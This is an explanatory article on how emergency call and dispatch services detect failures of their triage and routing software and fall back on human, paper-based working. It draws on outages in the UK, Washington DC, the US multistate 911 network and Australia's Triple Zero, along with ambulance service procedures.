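# Human fallback when automated triage or routing fails in emergency and other time-critical services

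## What do triage and routing systems do, and in what ways do they fail?

Emergency call centres, ambulance control rooms, hospitals and air traffic services use software to decide who gets help first and where each case should go. Triage sorts cases by urgency so that staff serve the most urgent first. Routing sends each call or case to the centre, team or vehicle that should handle it. Emergencies and flights continue when the software stops, so every such service needs a fallback, which is the arrangement of people, software or both that keeps the service running when the normal system fails. What a fallback has to replace depends on what the software was doing, and an emergency call uses nearly all of the software's functions.

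### From dialling to an ambulance

In the United Kingdom a person who needs an ambulance dials 999 or 112. The public made 35 million of these calls in 2022, or about 67 a minute, according to the UK government's *Public Emergency Call Service disruption, Sunday 25 June 2023* (2024). Ambulance calls made up 53%, police calls 44%, and fire and coastguard calls nearly all the rest. An ambulance call goes through three stages.

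In the first stage, the caller's phone company recognises the emergency number and passes the call, free of charge, to a platform that the telecoms company BT runs for all the networks. The second stage begins when a BT agent answers and asks which service the caller wants. BT aims to answer 95% of calls within five seconds. Its agents also do a rough form of triage by listening, filtering out about 30% of calls as misdials, repeats or nuisance calls. Meanwhile, BT's system automatically obtains the caller's phone number and location.

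Both items matter later. Control room staff use the number to ring back if the line drops. The location settles the next routing step, because each police force, ambulance service and fire service covers its own area, and BT's agent has to transfer the call to the right one of 144 control rooms. (The UK government's *999 and 112* has newer figures, for 2024: 37.7 million calls and 142 control rooms.)

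Emergency callers were easy to locate when they used landlines. By 2024 about 77% of calls came from mobiles, for which the quality of location data varies considerably. Under BT's contract terms with the mobile networks, the data may give only the centre and size of the phone cell the caller is in, or a notice that the network cannot locate the caller. A newer service, Advanced Mobile Location, has the handset report its own position. This narrows the search from several square kilometres to a radius of 30 metres, according to ITPro's *BT, EE & HTC join forces to step up accuracy*.

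The third stage takes place in the ambulance control room, where software supplies a script of triage questions, ranks the cases, and helps staff choose a vehicle. In Washington, D.C., for example, the Office of Unified Communications runs the city's only 911 centre and described its process to the city council in the *OUC FY24-FY25 POH Questionnaire* (2025). A call taker first confirms the address by comparing what the caller says with the position the phone reports. The call taker then works through a scripted protocol, and the answers determine the type of emergency and the response. The city's fire and ambulance department has added its own triggers to the script, so certain answers send the caller to a nurse on the telephone instead of sending an ambulance. Transfers to the nurses rose significantly after the current script was introduced in February 2024, which suggests that the script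 can have a large effect on the response callers receive.

The call taker then sends an electronic record to a dispatcher, who directs the crews. Both use a computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system, which the control room uses to log calls, rank them and assign vehicles. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *OUC’s Risk Mitigation Infrastructure* (2026) describes how CAD and mapping software together pinpoint the address and track the vehicles. Tracking lets the dispatcher choose a suitable vehicle, since the nearest ambulance's crew may be busy with another patient. The dispatcher sends a crew and passes on updates by radio, and the ambulance arrives.

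Other services split the work differently. In a hospital emergency department, a nurse triages arriving patients by giving each an urgency level, which sets the order of the waiting list, and the electronic record routes test orders and referrals to the right laboratory or team. In air traffic control, the work is nearly all routing. Software reads the flight plan that an airline files before departure, works out which blocks of airspace the aircraft will cross, and passes the details to the controllers responsible for each block. The limited ordering is done by separate software, which allots take-off times when a block is full, based more on capacity than on urgency.

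### What a fallback consists of

In a staff-run backup, people do the software's work by hand, with paper, telephone and radio. Washington used one on 2 August 2024, when its CAD system went down. Call takers wrote the details of each emergency on a four-part form, and runners carried the copies across the room to the police, fire and ambulance dispatchers, according to Fox 5 DC's *DC addresses problems with 911 call center response following outage*.

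A software backup is a second system that takes over the work of the first. It can stand idle until needed or run alongside the main system all the time. The D.C. Office of Unified Communications reported in *Event background* (2016) that it ran its regular and backup call centres together for a time after an electrical fault interrupted the city's 911 service that August.

Failover is the switch from the normal system to the software backup. It may happen automatically, or a person may have to start it. If the switch fails, even a sound backup is of little use until someone fixes the switch.

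Escalation means passing a case or decision to someone with more skill or authority. In normal operation, this happens routinely as control room supervisors step in on difficult calls. During a failure, escalation must also reach someone with the authority to declare that the normal system can no longer handle the work.

### Four kinds of failure

In a **total loss**, nothing gets through the failed stage. For 79 minutes on the morning of 25 June 2023, nobody in the United Kingdom could connect to 999. Paper forms in the control rooms don't help when the first or second stage fails this way, because the calls never reach the people holding the forms. The fallback has to come before the failed stage, as either another platform that can receive the calls or another number that the public already knows to ring.

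A total loss inside one control room calls for nearly the opposite. On 2 August 2024 Washington's dispatch screens were black for two hours while the separate telephone system kept working. Calls kept coming in, but dispatchers had lost the system they used to rank emergencies and track vehicles. A staff-run backup fits that case well, because the staff can still talk to callers by phone and to crews by radio. Describing an outage as "total" is therefore clear only if the description names the stage affected, since this one was total for the dispatchers but partial for the chain as a whole.

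**Partial loss.** Some calls, some terminals or some tasks fail while others carry on. The best-measured example comes from the United States. In April 2014 a routing hub in Colorado stopped directing calls to 81 call centres in seven states, as the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, set out in the FCC's *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014). More than 6,600 calls never arrived. Yet some did. In the three states with a full breakdown (Washington, Minnesota and North Carolina), callers made 6,410 attempts and 792 succeeded, and their chances depended heavily on the phone in their hand:

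| Type of phone | Attempts | Calls that got through | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landline | 2,347 | 709 | 30% |
| Internet telephone | 465 | 40 | 9% |
| Mobile | 3,598 | 43 | 1% |

The regulator's investigators were not certain why any calls got through. Their best guess was that these calls went via a second hub in Miami.

When only part of a system fails, the people in charge can divert the work of the broken part or move everything to the backup. Diverting is less disruptive, and telephone networks have ways to do it. BT has "buddying" procedures between emergency services, and second and third numbers to try when a control room does not answer its main line. Moving everything lets all staff work the same way again, but it reduces the working part of the service to the backup's level. Running both at once avoids that, but then some staff work on paper and others on screens, and neither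 record shows every case. If the fault is very small, staff can probably just move to another desk. Some of Washington's incidents in 2024 affected only two or three computers, according to the local radio station WTOP in *Aging technology, IT failures largely to blame for DC 911 breakdowns* (2024).

**Loss of data.** Calls connect without the information that should come with them. When BT moved 999 calls to its software backup in June 2023, control room staff had to ask callers where they were, because the backup did not supply locations in the usual way. Asking for missing information lengthens every call when staff have the least time to spare, and it works only if the caller can speak and knows the address. In the US, phones without a service plan can reach 911 but have no number for the centre to ring back.

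Dispatchers can also lose data about vehicles. When Washington's CAD system failed at 12:40 on 2 August, they lost the live list of available crews. At 12:53 they sent several units to a five-month-old baby in cardiac arrest, unable to see that one of them, Medic 31, was already on another call. The ambulance crew treating the baby learned this at 13:05 and left for hospital at 13:14, but the baby died.

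It is hard to say how much the lost data contributed. The fire chief told reporters that the outage had not degraded the child's care, and the department's acting medical director said that the child had no pulse when the first responders arrived or afterwards, as WTOP reported. The family's first call, which rang out for 54 seconds at 12:39, began before the software failed, and the centre's director blamed that wait on a staff shortage. Still, a paramedic unit that could not come was listed to respond to a dying infant. A paper form that records callers but not crews lacks the unit tracking that a CAD system provides, and the city later introduced new procedures for tracking crews in manual mode.

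A system can produce **wrong output** even when it appears healthy, calls connect and no data are missing. A crew may be sent to the wrong street, or a triage script may rank a stroke below a sprained ankle. The second error is called under-triage, which means ranking an urgent case as less urgent than it is. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General found that slow coordination between Washington's city agencies delays updates to the map data the 911 centre uses, which could lead to wrong addresses.

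Failover does not fix a fault like this if the backup loads the same map, and staff will not switch to paper because they have no sign that anything is wrong. Staff can catch the fault by checking every call against a source that does not share it. They need permission to overrule the screen and a supervisor to consult when in doubt. Washington's comparison of the caller's own words with the phone's reported position is one such check. This kind of check is most needed where an AI model ranks the calls, because a wrong ranking can look just like a right one.

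Nobody has a reliable count of such errors. The D.C. Office of Unified Communications told the council that in the 2024 fiscal year it sent help to the wrong place or for the wrong purpose 18 times in 1.68 million calls, or about once in 93,000, and that its own staff caused every error. That rate is better read as a minimum, because the office can count only the errors that somebody noticed. In the years the Inspector General examined, the office's reviewers listened only to a random selection of calls and those that had drawn complaints. Attributing every error to staff also hides any case in which a person accepted a wrong address from the software. In December 2025 the office introduced automated review, which it describes as covering all 911 calls. By the following spring it reported evaluating just over 65,000 calls since January, far fewer than it would receive in that time at 1.68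 million calls a year.

### How often fallbacks are needed

Outages that stop the software outright are easier to count, though the counts depend on how an outage is defined. Washington's CAD system usually has one or two a year, the city administrator, Kevin Donahue, told reporters in August 2024. NBC Washington's *The severity of DC's 911 outages is coming into focus* reported 18 disruptions in under nine months, beginning in December 2023, eight of them widespread (seven in another version of the story). Three days before the city published its total, the trade article *Criminal Probe of D.C. 9-1-1 Center Underway* (Nicol, 2024) reported "at least seven" unplanned outages for the calendar year.

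If the usual one or two a year counts only outages that affect the whole room, it should be compared with the eight, and Washington was having as many outages in a month or so as it normally had in a year. An outside review found several root causes for the run of outages, some of them in ageing equipment that could not keep up with demand. The outage of 2 August had a different cause. A contractor sent a software change to every device in the centre instead of to a few test machines.

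National figures are scarcer. The United Kingdom's 999 service, which dates from 1937, had never failed nationwide before June 2023, but that record leaves out failures within any one of its 144 control rooms. In the United States, communications providers must report an outage to the FCC if it lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect 900,000 user-minutes, which for a half-hour outage means 30,000 people. These reports are presumptively confidential. The rule applies to phone and internet companies, so the reports would not ordinarily include a dispatch system that fails inside a control room while the phones still work. FCC staff warned that "sunny day" outages, which are not caused by storms or disasters, were increasing, and blamed the mixing of old and new technology, but that warning dates from 2014.

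If each of Britain's 144 control rooms lost its dispatch software as often as Washington does in an ordinary year, once or twice, the country would have 144 to 288 such outages a year, or roughly one every day or two. Nothing shows that British control rooms do fail at this rate. Even if they did, someone who works 40 hours a week is on duty for about a quarter of all hours, and so would experience a real outage only once every two to four years.

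## How is a failure noticed, and who decides to switch to the backup?

A fallback starts only after a person or monitoring system detects the fault, someone judges how serious it is, and someone with authority orders the switch. Callers keep failing to get through during these steps. The delay tends to be longest in a silent failure, which raises no alarm, or none that staff recognise as serious. A silent failure in the United States in 2014 lasted about six hours, and one in Australia in 2025 lasted nearly 14 hours, although a remedy was available from the start in both.

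### Six hours with a working backup

The Colorado hub that stopped delivering 911 calls in April 2014 belonged to Intrado, a company that does part of the 911 work for over 3,000 of the roughly 6,000 emergency call centres in the United States. Its software numbered each call it sent over an older type of telephone line, up to a maximum that Intrado had set. The count reached that maximum at 11:54 p.m. Pacific time on 9 April, and the software stopped assigning lines. Centres with newer, internet-based lines still received calls, but calls to the others timed out.

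No alarm sounded for an hour, although the hub generated thousands of alarms from 12:54 a.m. (about 4,500, according to Washington State's 911 office). Intrado's system administrator had accepted a default setting that classed them as low-level, and staff received them grouped together in a summary. This classification also kept the fault from triggering automatic rerouting to Intrado's second hub in Miami, which could have taken the calls at once. For several hours, staff also believed the trouble was connected to an unrelated 911 outage in northern Oregon that night.

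Meanwhile, other organisations were finding evidence that calls were failing. The FCC pieced together the order of events:

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:54 p.m. | The counter reaches its limit and calls begin to fail |
| 12:54 a.m. | The first low-level alarms appear at the Colorado hub |
| 12:58 a.m. | CenturyLink, the phone company serving Washington State's call centres, warns Intrado (by CenturyLink's account) |
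| 1:35 a.m. | A county call centre tells Frontier, a local phone company, that some 911 calls are not getting through |
| About 2:00 a.m. | Intrado grasps how widespread the problem is |
| By 2:20 a.m. | AT&T is receiving alarms about 911 calls failing on other networks |
| 2:45 a.m. | TCS, a call-routing firm, warns the phone company Comcast |
| About 6:00 a.m. | Intrado identifies the fault and switches to Miami by hand |

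TCS noticed the outage without any access to the broken hub. Comcast asked TCS where to route each 911 call from its customers, and when the call arrived, the receiving centre normally queried TCS for the caller's number and address. TCS compared the number of routing requests with the number of location queries, which would reveal any break between the two steps, whatever its cause. That morning it received far fewer location queries than routing requests, and the gap set off an alarm. Comcast and TCS then arranged to send Comcast's callers to an emergency call centre that TCS ran itself, about three hours before Intrado made its own switch.

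Most other signs of the outage did not prompt action as quickly. Officials at three Washington call centres told the regulator that they had rung CenturyLink and waited on hold for half an hour. CenturyLink sent a mass email at about 3 a.m., but many of the addresses were wrong. Washington's call centres had no contract with Intrado. CenturyLink did, but it could not reroute the calls itself. Officials at the affected centres in California, which relied on Verizon, learned of the outage only when FCC staff contacted them during the investigation.

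Service returned almost immediately after the switch. By then more than 6,600 calls had failed, though nobody appears to have died as a result. Within weeks Intrado had raised the counter's limit and begun checking its value weekly. It had also trained staff in switching hubs and added an alarm that compares successful calls with total calls over each 15-minute period. The FCC concluded that the technical changes would most likely have prevented the outage had they been in place.

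In April 2015 the FCC (2015) announced settlements of $16 million with CenturyLink and $1.4 million with Intrado, a month after a $3.4 million settlement with Verizon. It set the amounts by the number of call centres each company served, so Intrado, which owned the faulty software, paid the least. Most of the money came from the companies that had hired Intrado, which gives them a reason to check its work. All three companies also had to adopt plans for detecting future outages, notifying call centres promptly, and keeping those centres' contact details up to date.

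### Triple Zero, September 2025

Australia's emergency number is 000, or Triple Zero. Telstra, the country's largest phone company, answers all the calls under a government contract, much as BT does in the United Kingdom. Every other phone company must deliver its customers' emergency calls to Telstra.

On 18 September 2025, an engineer from Nokia, which runs network operations for the phone company Optus, took a firewall, a device that filters network traffic, out of service to upgrade it. It was the sixteenth of 18 firewalls. Ordinary calls automatically took another path, but emergency (Triple Zero) calls did not, and nobody had diverted them. For nearly 14 hours, about three quarters of the Triple Zero calls from Optus customers in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales failed. The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government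 control, Senate inquiry recommends* reports that 605 calls were potentially affected, of which 455 appear not to have connected.

Kerry Schott, a former director of NBN, Australia's national broadband company, reviewed the outage for Optus's board. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*, a critical commentary on the review, recounts her finding that an engineer had isolated the firewall as a precaution. In six earlier upgrades of that type of firewall, engineers had left the equipment in service, so they had not needed to divert calls. This time Nokia chose a 2022 procedure that called for isolation but did not automatically include a diversion, and three reviewers missed the omission.

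Nokia and Optus both received alerts during the upgrade. Nokia's engineers took theirs for a false alarm caused by the work. Optus's engineers opened an incident and asked Nokia's command centre whether the alert was related to the upgrade, but nobody investigated further. The engineers who checked the network afterwards did not notice that more calls were failing. Optus also monitored Triple Zero calls only as a national total, which hid a failure confined to some regions. Five customers told an Optus call centre that their emergency calls were not working, but its staff did not escalate the reports, according to AAP's *Optus sued by watchdog over triple zero network outage*.

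Telstra did not notice the loss either. It answers about 32,000 emergency calls a day, and told a Senate inquiry that the change in volume was within normal daily variation, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. At that average rate, it would receive about 18,700 calls in 14 hours, so the 455 missing calls would be only 2.4% of the total, although they were 75% of the calls made over the affected part of Optus's network.

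As a further safeguard, Australia requires another network to carry an emergency call when the caller's own network is unavailable, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *DITRDCSA Opening Statement*. Phones do this by "camping on" to a rival network, but only 66 of the 605 affected phone numbers got through this way. Schott found that camping on could take 40 to 60 seconds, as reported in iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on*, and few people in an emergency will wait that long without hearing an answer.

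An earlier fix may have contributed to the problem. Optus had cut a timer from 600 seconds to 10 so that certain Google phones could retry sooner after a failed emergency call. The timer governs how long the network keeps trying to connect such a call. Schott thought this setting was the only significant difference between how Optus and other Australian networks handled Triple Zero calls. Optus has since put it back to 600 seconds.

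Once Optus understood the fault, it underestimated the damage. Shortly after 2:20 p.m. it sent Telstra two text messages, one second apart. The first reported a problem with Triple Zero calls, possibly since 3 a.m., and the second said that Optus had fixed it by undoing the network change and that only about ten calls were affected. The true number was roughly 45 times higher. A follow-up email to Telstra went astray because of a typing error in the address. Notices to the government went to an obsolete address and sat unread for over a day, according to Muzaffar (2025), in *Australia’s telecom company sent outage alerts to wrong emails*. Such delays matter because phone companies and emergency services use the list of failed calls to make welfare checks, contacting each caller to see whether they still need help.

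Counts of the deaths linked to the outage differ. Early reports gave four, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. The news site Region linked two deaths in South Australia and one in Western Australia to the failed calls, and reported that a fourth, of an infant, was probably unrelated. Optus eventually put the number at two. Schott also gave two and said the police had made the link, according to The Nightly's *Optus taken to Federal Court by ACMA over deadly triple zero outage* (2026). Coroners were still investigating in September 2026, so no count is final.

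Schott blamed carelessness and a lack of discipline in following procedure. Surfing Complexity objects that engineers followed the procedure they had chosen and checked, and that the review never explains why dismissing the alerts seemed reasonable at the time. If upgrades routinely set off harmless alerts, urging engineers to take more care will not help them recognize a dangerous one. They need a separate measurement that stays steady during a harmless upgrade, such as the share of emergency calls that connect in each region.

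Australia's telecoms regulator, ACMA (2026), took Optus Mobile to the Federal Court in July 2026. It alleges that the company breached two legal duties on 1,005 occasions, by failing to give callers access to the emergency service and failing to carry their calls to it. The court has yet to rule. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 for each breach, or about A$251 million for 1,005. Optus companies had already paid more than A$12 million over an outage in November 2023.

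In September 2026, another Optus fault disrupted some emergency calls for 76 minutes, as reported in The Straits Times' *Australia vows to bolster resilience of telco networks after Optus outage*. A Senate committee reported the same month and made 11 recommendations, set out in Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra’s hands*. They included a public body to take over Telstra's role, civil penalties for unreliable networks, and mandatory roaming, which would let customers use a rival network when their own is down. The committee also criticized ACMA for slow reporting and opaque investigations.

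A public body might not have noticed the 2025 outage any sooner. Telstra's systems worked normally that day, and the missing calls never reached them. A new operator wouldn't see such missing calls either unless it received call counts from the phone companies. Roaming has a similar limitation, since emergency calls could already use other networks but phones were slow to switch to them.

### Detecting a fault from outside the system

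Monitoring failed in both outages because staff relied on alarms from the failing equipment or on totals too broad to show a local loss. There are at least three ways to avoid this.

**Synthetic test calls.** A machine places an emergency call every few minutes from an ordinary phone, and a receiver at the far end confirms that it arrived. If a call doesn't arrive, staff get an alarm. When a fault blocks a share *f* of calls at random, the chance that at least one of *n* test calls fails is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Two test calls would therefore reveal the fault 94% of the time if 75% of calls were failing, but even 100 would miss it more than a third of the time if only 1% were.

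Test calls have to follow the same path as the real calls. A test call to an ordinary number would have connected throughout the Optus outage, and so would an emergency call placed from Sydney if it passed through a different firewall. Covering every path would take many calls. If three phone companies each tested 20 regions every five minutes, they would make 17,280 calls a day, more than half as many as Telstra answers from the public. An automatic receiver would have to take the test calls to spare the staff, so the tests would not check whether anyone is answering. Australian rules also require phone companies to minimise non-genuine emergency calls, though Schott advised customers to test their own phones.

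**End-to-end ratios** use real calls, so they add no load. The operator compares the number of calls that enter the chain with the number that reach a person, as TCS did in 2014 and Intrado now does every 15 minutes. In the three states with full figures, 88% of the attempts that night failed. An alarm on a 15-minute ratio would probably have sounded by about 12:10 a.m., almost six hours before Intrado switched.

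Failures are hard to detect when there are few calls. The Optus outage had 605 callers over 14 hours, or about 11 in each 15-minute period, of whom eight would fail to get through. That many failures are easy to spot, but a single region at 4 a.m. might produce only four calls in a period. Suppose 5% of emergency calls normally fail to connect for harmless reasons, such as the caller hanging up. An alarm that sounds when at least three of the four calls fail would go off by chance in about one period in 2,000, or once every three weeks. With 20 regions there would be nearly one false alarm a day, and staff would learn to ignore them. Counting calls over a longer period or a wider region reduces false alarms but also delays or hides real ones.

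**Reports from receiving centres** depend on staff noticing that the phones have gone quiet. This takes longest where calls are fewest. If a centre normally gets *m* calls an hour at random times, the chance of an hour with no calls is e⁻ᵐ. A centre that averages three calls an hour will have a silent hour about 5% of the time. To be 99.9% sure that something was wrong, its staff would have to wait about two hours and 20 minutes, while staff at a centre that averages 60 calls an hour would have to wait about seven minutes. This may help to explain why some centres in thinly populated California counties noticed nothing that night.

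Receiving centres and members of the public can still help detect a failure if they know whom to ring and someone answers. A report of a failed emergency call should go straight to the network's engineers, since five such reports in a few hours are much stronger evidence of a network fault than five complaints about ordinary calls.

None of these methods will catch a call that connects but gets the wrong priority, which is a harder problem when an AI model does the triage.

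### Is it worth switching?

After a fault is detected, someone still has to decide whether to switch, because the backup may not work either. If a service receives 10 emergency calls a minute, 40% of them are failing, and its engineers expect a repair in 60 minutes, not switching would lose 10 × 60 × 0.4 = 240 calls.

Switching takes five minutes, during which calls go on failing at the same rate, so 20 are lost. If the backup works, it then handles every call. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it fails and no calls get through for 60 minutes, losing 600. (The United Kingdom went without 999 for 79 minutes in June 2023, so an hour is realistic.) The expected loss is 20 + 0.1 × 600 = 80 calls, a third of the loss from staying.

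The choice becomes even when the chance of failure is about 37%, because 20 + 0.367 × 600 is 240. In general, switching loses fewer calls when

*p* < *f* × (*R* − *s*) / *T*

where *p* is the chance that the backup fails, *f* the share of calls now failing, *R* the minutes until repair, *s* the minutes the switch takes and *T* the minutes of total loss if it goes wrong. The number of calls a minute cancels out, so a quiet service should apply the same rule as a busy one.

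The decision to switch depends heavily on the estimated repair time. With a 10% chance of failure and 40% of calls failing, switching is better only if the repair will take more than 20 minutes. Engineers who keep believing they are 15 minutes from a fix will keep deciding to wait, and may still be waiting hours later. In 2014 Intrado spent hours looking for the cause before it switched, though to try the other hub it needed to know only that calls were failing in Colorado and that Miami could take them.

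Switching is much safer if the staff can switch back. Suppose that they can return to the damaged system 10 minutes after a failed switch. They would lose 100 calls in those 10 minutes and 180 more over the remaining 45 minutes before the repair. The break-even chance of failure rises from 37% to about 79%.

Counting lost calls can also mislead, because people redial. If each attempt fails at random 40% of the time, a caller who tries three times will be shut out only 6.4% of the time. Staying on the damaged system would then leave about 38 people without help in the hour. Switching would leave three without help in the first five minutes and an average of 60 more afterwards, given a 10% chance that the backup fails. On those numbers, the service should not switch.

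But failures often aren't random. An Optus customer whose calls went through the isolated firewall could redial all morning with little chance of success, and in 2014 mobile callers in three states got through 1% of the time. Before deciding, a supervisor should find out whether the same numbers keep failing. If they do, redialling won't help those callers and the original calculation applies.

### Who should hold the authority?

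The FCC thought an automatic switch would have been the best answer in 2014, and Intrado later moved partway towards one. Since May 2014, each of its hubs has rerouted individual calls that it cannot complete to the other hub. This avoids most of the risk described above, because the call has already failed and the caller is little worse off if the second hub is broken too.

It also avoids having to decide whether the first hub as a whole has failed. But a large fault can send a surge of calls to the second hub, and callers redialling add to it, which can exceed the backup's capacity. Such redialling has contributed to several very large outages of internet-based phone services. Automatic rerouting also needs the software to detect that a call has failed, and in both outages it did not do so for the calls that mattered.

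A person therefore needs the power to switch, preferably someone already on shift, because the service in the example loses four calls for every minute of delay. If a supervisor spends 20 minutes trying to reach a manager at home, it loses 80 calls, as many as it would expect to lose by switching immediately. The person on shift also needs the skill to carry out the switch. King County, which includes Seattle, told the FCC that in 2014 Intrado had to call in technicians and engineers from home, which delayed the rerouting by several hours.

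One argument against giving junior staff this power is that the Nokia engineer who isolated the firewall was using judgement to reduce risk and made matters worse. It would be safer to authorise one rehearsed, reversible action when a measured threshold is passed. For example, a rule might require the shift supervisor to switch to the backup if fewer than 80% of calls have connected for five minutes and no repair in progress will finish within 20 minutes. The supervisor would not need to know the cause and would inform managers afterwards. The right figures depend on the service's own values for the formula.

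Blame affects whether anyone uses the power to switch. Information Age reported that, after the Schott review, Optus's chairman said the company would impose financial penalties on staff it held accountable and dismiss some of them. An engineer who expects to be punished for a switch that goes wrong, but not for waiting, has a strong reason to wait. Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* reports that the review also criticised a workplace culture that slows responses to a crisis. Schott favoured a small team of trained staff who can adapt as events unfold, rather than a thick manual covering every scenario.

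The hardest cases involve more than one company. Nokia and Optus each had an alert, and neither investigated the other's. When Telstra's mobile network failed in July 2026, an outside review found "gaps in ownership, visibility and operational support" for the timing system at fault, and these gaps slowed the search for the cause, according to CNA's *Telstra CEO says external review finds network timing system caused July outage*. A contract can name the person who may order a switch to the backup, and require the supplier to carry out the order or explain a refusal within a few minutes. It can also let the customer bypass the supplier. Comcast could do this in 2014 because its routing firm already ran an emergency call centre that could take the calls.

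## How does an emergency service run by hand, and how many staff does it take?

Once a supervisor orders the switch to paper, people have to carry information across a room that the software used to send instantly. South East Coast Ambulance Service, which covers Kent, Surrey and Sussex in England, had to work without its CAD system in 2022. According to its *Updated statement*, it declared a critical incident on 10 November after losing the system and falling back on reserve telephones, and had the system back in a limited form by 18 November. Ten months later, the service produced 23 pages of detailed instructions for staff, the *CAD Outage Paper Working Procedure* (2023).

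### Going over to paper

The service has two control rooms, East and West, and also handles calls to 111, the National Health Service (NHS) line for less urgent problems. Staff who notice a fault tell a team leader or the Emergency Operations Centre Manager, who runs the control room. The manager checks with the other sites whether the system has failed in one room or all of them, then hands out a printed action card for each role. The manager also sets the telephones to a paper-working mode and asks BT's agents to pass on each caller's details by voice.

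Next the manager finds more people. Training, audits and office work stop so that everyone with control room training can return to the floor. Some call handlers from the 111 service move across, and the manager may suspend meal breaks. Clinicians who work from home travel to the nearest control room, because they can't be handed paper cards at home. In each room a "loggist" writes down the commanders' decisions.

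Staff also need to know which patients were already waiting when the screens failed. Each site keeps a laptop, the Fallback Guardian, that copies the live case lists from the CAD system. When the system fails, staff print these lists, and dispatchers use them to set up their boards. Without the laptop, dispatchers would have to work out from memory and radio calls who was still waiting for an ambulance.

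### How a card crosses the room

The call taker fills in a T-card, a T-shaped card that slots into a board. The minimum entry is the date, the call taker's name and extension, the time of the call, whether the patient is breathing and conscious, the reason for the call, the caller's number, the address with its postcode, and the time at which triage ended. If the patient needs advice and not an ambulance, the call taker also writes the advice in full. Each case has a paper reference of one letter and five digits, and the card comes in two copies. It then travels as follows:

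1. The call taker triages the patient and holds up the card.
2. A runner collects it, checks that it is complete and legible, and carries it to the "gate keeper", who stands between the call takers and the dispatchers in an orange tabard.
3. The gate keeper checks the card against a template and sends it back to the call taker if anything is missing.
4. If the patient needs an ambulance, a second runner takes the card to the dispatcher for that area.
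5. If the patient needs only advice, the first runner takes the card to the senior clinician. Cards for addresses outside the region go to a separate desk, where someone telephones the right ambulance service.

For Category 1 calls, the most urgent, the call taker holds up the top copy with a purple card as soon as they have written down the minimum details, and keeps the bottom copy until the call ends. This lets a crew set off while the call taker is still talking. For every other category, the call taker finishes the triage questions first, so the extra minutes spent writing by hand also delay the ambulance.

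The gate keeper is a possible bottleneck. The service holds at least 20,000 cards, which it estimates would last about ten days of outage. That is about 2,000 cards a day, or one every 43 seconds. If the two rooms shared the work equally and every card went through a gate keeper, each gate keeper would have about 86 seconds per card on average, and much less at busy times.

Triage changes less than the paperwork during an outage. The service's question script, NHS Pathways, has a standalone version called Solo that runs without the CAD system. Call takers read the questions from Solo and copy the result onto the card, and team leaders have to make sure that everyone has the current version open. Other services use printed cards. Texas A&M University's ambulance service in the United States keeps a spare dispatch computer that cannot run its triage program, so dispatchers using it work through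 printed question cards and enter the resulting codes themselves, according to Texas A&M EMS's *CAD Failures*. Both methods keep the ranking rules the same, which matters because new rules would add triage errors to the delay.

Some safeguards have no paper version. Call takers can no longer text callers a link that shows their position through the location app what3words. The review of overdose and suicide calls stops because it depends on the CAD system, so the senior clinician has to look for these cases among the cards. The service also stops its second check of calls in the two least urgent categories. A service may not identify every such function in advance. KentOnline's *IT problems plague ambulance service as crews fail to access defibrillators* (2016) described a fatal cardiac arrest at which nobody could open a public defibrillator, because the computer that normally supplied the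 access code had failed and the call taker had not been trained to find it by hand.

### Tracking the vehicles

Each dispatcher keeps a board with a card for every vehicle, listed by its radio call sign. The dispatcher reads out the time of the call, the address, the category, the nature of the problem, the patient's details, any danger at the scene and the paper reference. The crew writes this down. From then on the crew reports each change by radio: on the way, at the scene, leaving the scene, at the hospital, patient handed over, and free again. If a crew forgets one of these reports, the board wrongly shows it as busy or free.

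Moving vehicles between areas creates another risk, because two dispatchers could each think they control the same ambulance. The dispatcher who gives up a vehicle therefore marks it out of service, and the one who receives it writes a second card. Washington's dispatchers had no such record in August 2024, when they sent out Medic 31, which was already busy.

The paper system also reduces the number of responders. Community first responders are volunteers who often live close to the patient. When an outage begins, those travelling to a call must turn back at once, and those already with a patient leave when it is safe. Dispatchers keep the ambulances and specialist crews because they can reach them by radio.

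### Putting the records back

The control room manager starts paper working, but the IT incident manager and the team that looks after critical systems decide when to end it. When the software returns, dispatchers mark every crew still on a paper case as out of service so that nobody assigns it a second patient. Trained staff then type in the cases that have never been assigned a vehicle, starting with Category 2 in order of time, followed by Categories 3 and 4 and timed requests from health professionals. Category 1 is not included, presumably because those patients should already have a crew.

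Staff enter closed cases later. They copy each case from its card, write the new eight-digit CAD number on the card, and record that number with the card's own number in a master spreadsheet. Another team checks the entries for errors. The paired numbers let an investigator or a hospital trace a patient through both sets of records. After its own outage, London's ambulance service found that numbers added afterwards could link calls to the wrong cases, and decided to use the card's identifier in the call log from the start.

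Typing the cards into the system afterwards takes staff away from the telephones, where callers have been waiting. If a room has filled in 90 cards and each takes an assumed three minutes to type, the job needs four and a half staff hours.

### Shorter American procedures

US procedures follow the same outline in far fewer pages. Under the Santa Barbara County Sheriff's Office's *Dispatch Center CAD System Failure Procedures* (2018, updated 2019), the supervisor or most senior dispatcher first tries other workstations. If only one has failed, the dispatcher restarts it or moves to another desk. If all have failed, everyone switches to paper cards and notepads immediately. The person in charge then notifies a list of people, including the software supplier, a neighbouring dispatch centre, the crews and the fire duty captain. Afterwards, dispatchers enter the missed cases through a tool for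 off-line incidents. The two-page document includes no gate keeper, runners or minimum list of details, which may suit a small room where the person taking the call sits near the person sending the crew.

In San Mateo County, California, dispatchers working by hand tracked all the vehicles sent to an incident on one card, under San Mateo County Health's *Dispatching in Manual Mode* (2004). The first ambulance with advanced life support received an incident number, and later vehicles used the same number. A separate radio log recorded what unassigned vehicles were doing.

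Under the Texas procedure, dispatchers start a paper log only after they have checked the network, restarted the program and then the computer, and tried the spare machine. This delay may matter little at a quiet campus service, but at 60 calls an hour, ten minutes of restarting would leave ten callers without a record. Santa Barbara's rule of starting the paper log first is therefore safer for a busy room.

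### Victoria, 20 November 2024

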